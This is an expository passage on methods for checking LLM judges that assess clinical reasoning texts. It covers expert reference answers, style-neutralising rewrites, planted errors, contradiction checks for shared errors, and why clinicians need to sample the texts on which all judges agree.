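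**Expert reference reasoning** addresses the cause of shared errors, because the judge no longer has to rely only on its own medical knowledge. In the D-dimer example, a reference stating that a normal result can't rule out a clot in a high-risk patient would let the judge spot the mistake. This is the best-supported way to improve the judge itself, because expert steps had a large effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

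How much a reference answer helps depends on what the judge still has to assess. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o received both the correct and an incorrect answer to each question, and its marks matched two human raters' 90% and 86% of the time. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the correct answer and matched human grades 84% of the time on a loose count, but 69% on a strict count that did not accept incomplete answers. Both judges are old models, but the second result suggests that a judge with the right answer may still misjudge whether a text covers enough of it, and comparing reasoning requires many such judgments.

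Experts can also share the models' errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model trained on medical writing may learn the same rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. Two clinicians who write the reference separately can catch each other's mistakes, but not a false belief common in their field.

**Rewriting all the texts in a common style** is meant to stop the judge from responding to presentation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials and explains why. Before judges compared its explanations with those of other systems, a language model rewrote them all as the same kind of prose, with instructions to preserve the content of each decision and remove differences in presentation.

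Such rewriting suits a comparison of explanations for a yes-or-no decision, but in a study of how models reason, the team may want to compare some of the presentation too. Suppose one text names a clot at once and lists the evidence for it, while another works through pneumonia and heart failure before settling on a clot. A rewriter could turn both into "a clot is likely because of these findings" and erase the difference. It might also correct a wrong argument without marking the change.

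The evidence that rewriting answers reduces bias is mixed. When Li, Sun and colleagues had a model neutralise the style of the students' answers, the preference leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. In a separate test on pairs that people had judged, paraphrasing did not reduce a GPT-4 judge's bias towards its students (17.8 before and 18.7 after). Adjusting the judge's scores with held-out examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

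A team can test rewriting by having the judge group the original and rewritten versions of the same texts, then comparing the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index. If the groupings differ, clinicians can read the texts that changed groups and decide whether the rewriting removed a distraction or an argument.

**Planted errors** test the judge on mistakes the team already knows about. A clinician changes one step in a sound explanation to make it wrong, and the judge assesses the two versions separately. It passes only if it accepts the sound version and rejects the altered one. A judge that accepts everything would be right on half the texts but pass none of the pairs.

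*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) applied this test to 15 models, using pairs of clinical notes in which one note had an error and the other did not. The models often gave the same verdict on both notes, even when they had located the relevant passage. The same model could be biased toward reporting errors in one language and toward overlooking them in another.

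A cheaper way to find shared errors needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, one true and one false. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those pairs, the contradictions reveal 6 shared errors. In the other 4, both models reject the true claim, so without an answer key their answers look the same as correct ones. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors.

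For a grouping study, the team can plant the same wrong argument, such as the claim about the D-dimer, in texts from several source models and see whether the judge reports it as a flaw or a consensus. Ideally, the team would plant errors that clinicians have found in real model output, because errors that are easy to invent may also be easy to spot.

### Why reviewing only the disputed texts is not enough

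If clinicians review only the texts on which judges disagree, to save time, they never see the texts on which all the judges make the same mistake.

Suppose the panel from the earlier calculation reads 1,000 texts, 50 of which mislead all three judges. The judges disagree on about 142 texts, and the majority is wrong on about 58. If clinicians read all 142 disputed texts and make no mistakes, they correct only 7 or 8 of the 58 errors. The other 50 are among the 858 texts on which the judges agreed. If the judges' errors were all independent, the same review would leave about one error.

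Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of the more accurate judge's errors that disagreement with a second judge reveals:

share revealed = 1 − (rate at which both err) / (error rate of the more accurate judge)

For two judges from this panel, it is 1 − 5.3/10 = 47%, compared with 90% for independent errors. Such a review can miss errors like the severe ones that most of the South African judges made together.

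Clinicians therefore need to read a random sample of the texts on which the judges agree. In this example, a sample of 100 would contain about six errors and would almost certainly contain at least one. Six errors in the sample would suggest about 51 among all 858 texts. This estimate is rough, since six in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%, but reviewing only disputed texts would give no estimate of these errors.

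The evaluation of VERDICT took its reference labels from five judges, all of them GPT-5 with different prompts, so they would probably share any gap in GPT-5's medical knowledge. A clinician checked 32 of the 552 labels, drawn about equally from four groups: those matched by both VERDICT and a rival system, by only VERDICT, by only the rival, and by neither. Both systems matched the label in 82% of all cases but in only about a quarter of the sample, so difficult cases would have counted far too much. To correct for this, the researchers gave each case that both systems matched a weight of about 3.3 (0.82 / 0.25) and each case that neither matched a weight of about 0.16.

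The clinician at first disagreed with 15 of the 32 labels. After reading the judges' reasons, the clinician changed 4 of those verdicts, kept 1 and called 10 ambiguous. Agreement rose from 53% to 81% if each ambiguous case counts as half an agreement, or to 97% if it counts as a full one. The first verdicts are better evidence about shared errors because the clinician had not yet seen the judges' arguments. Much of the disagreement was about how to treat information missing from a patient's record, which a clearer rule could have settled in advance.

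The sample should also cover each source model separately. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one system may not apply to another. If a team divides its 100 texts equally among four models and finds no judge errors in one model's 25, the judge's true error rate on that model could still be about 11%. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and source model against correct answers. Comparing four models this way may require reading several hundred texts on which every judge agreed.
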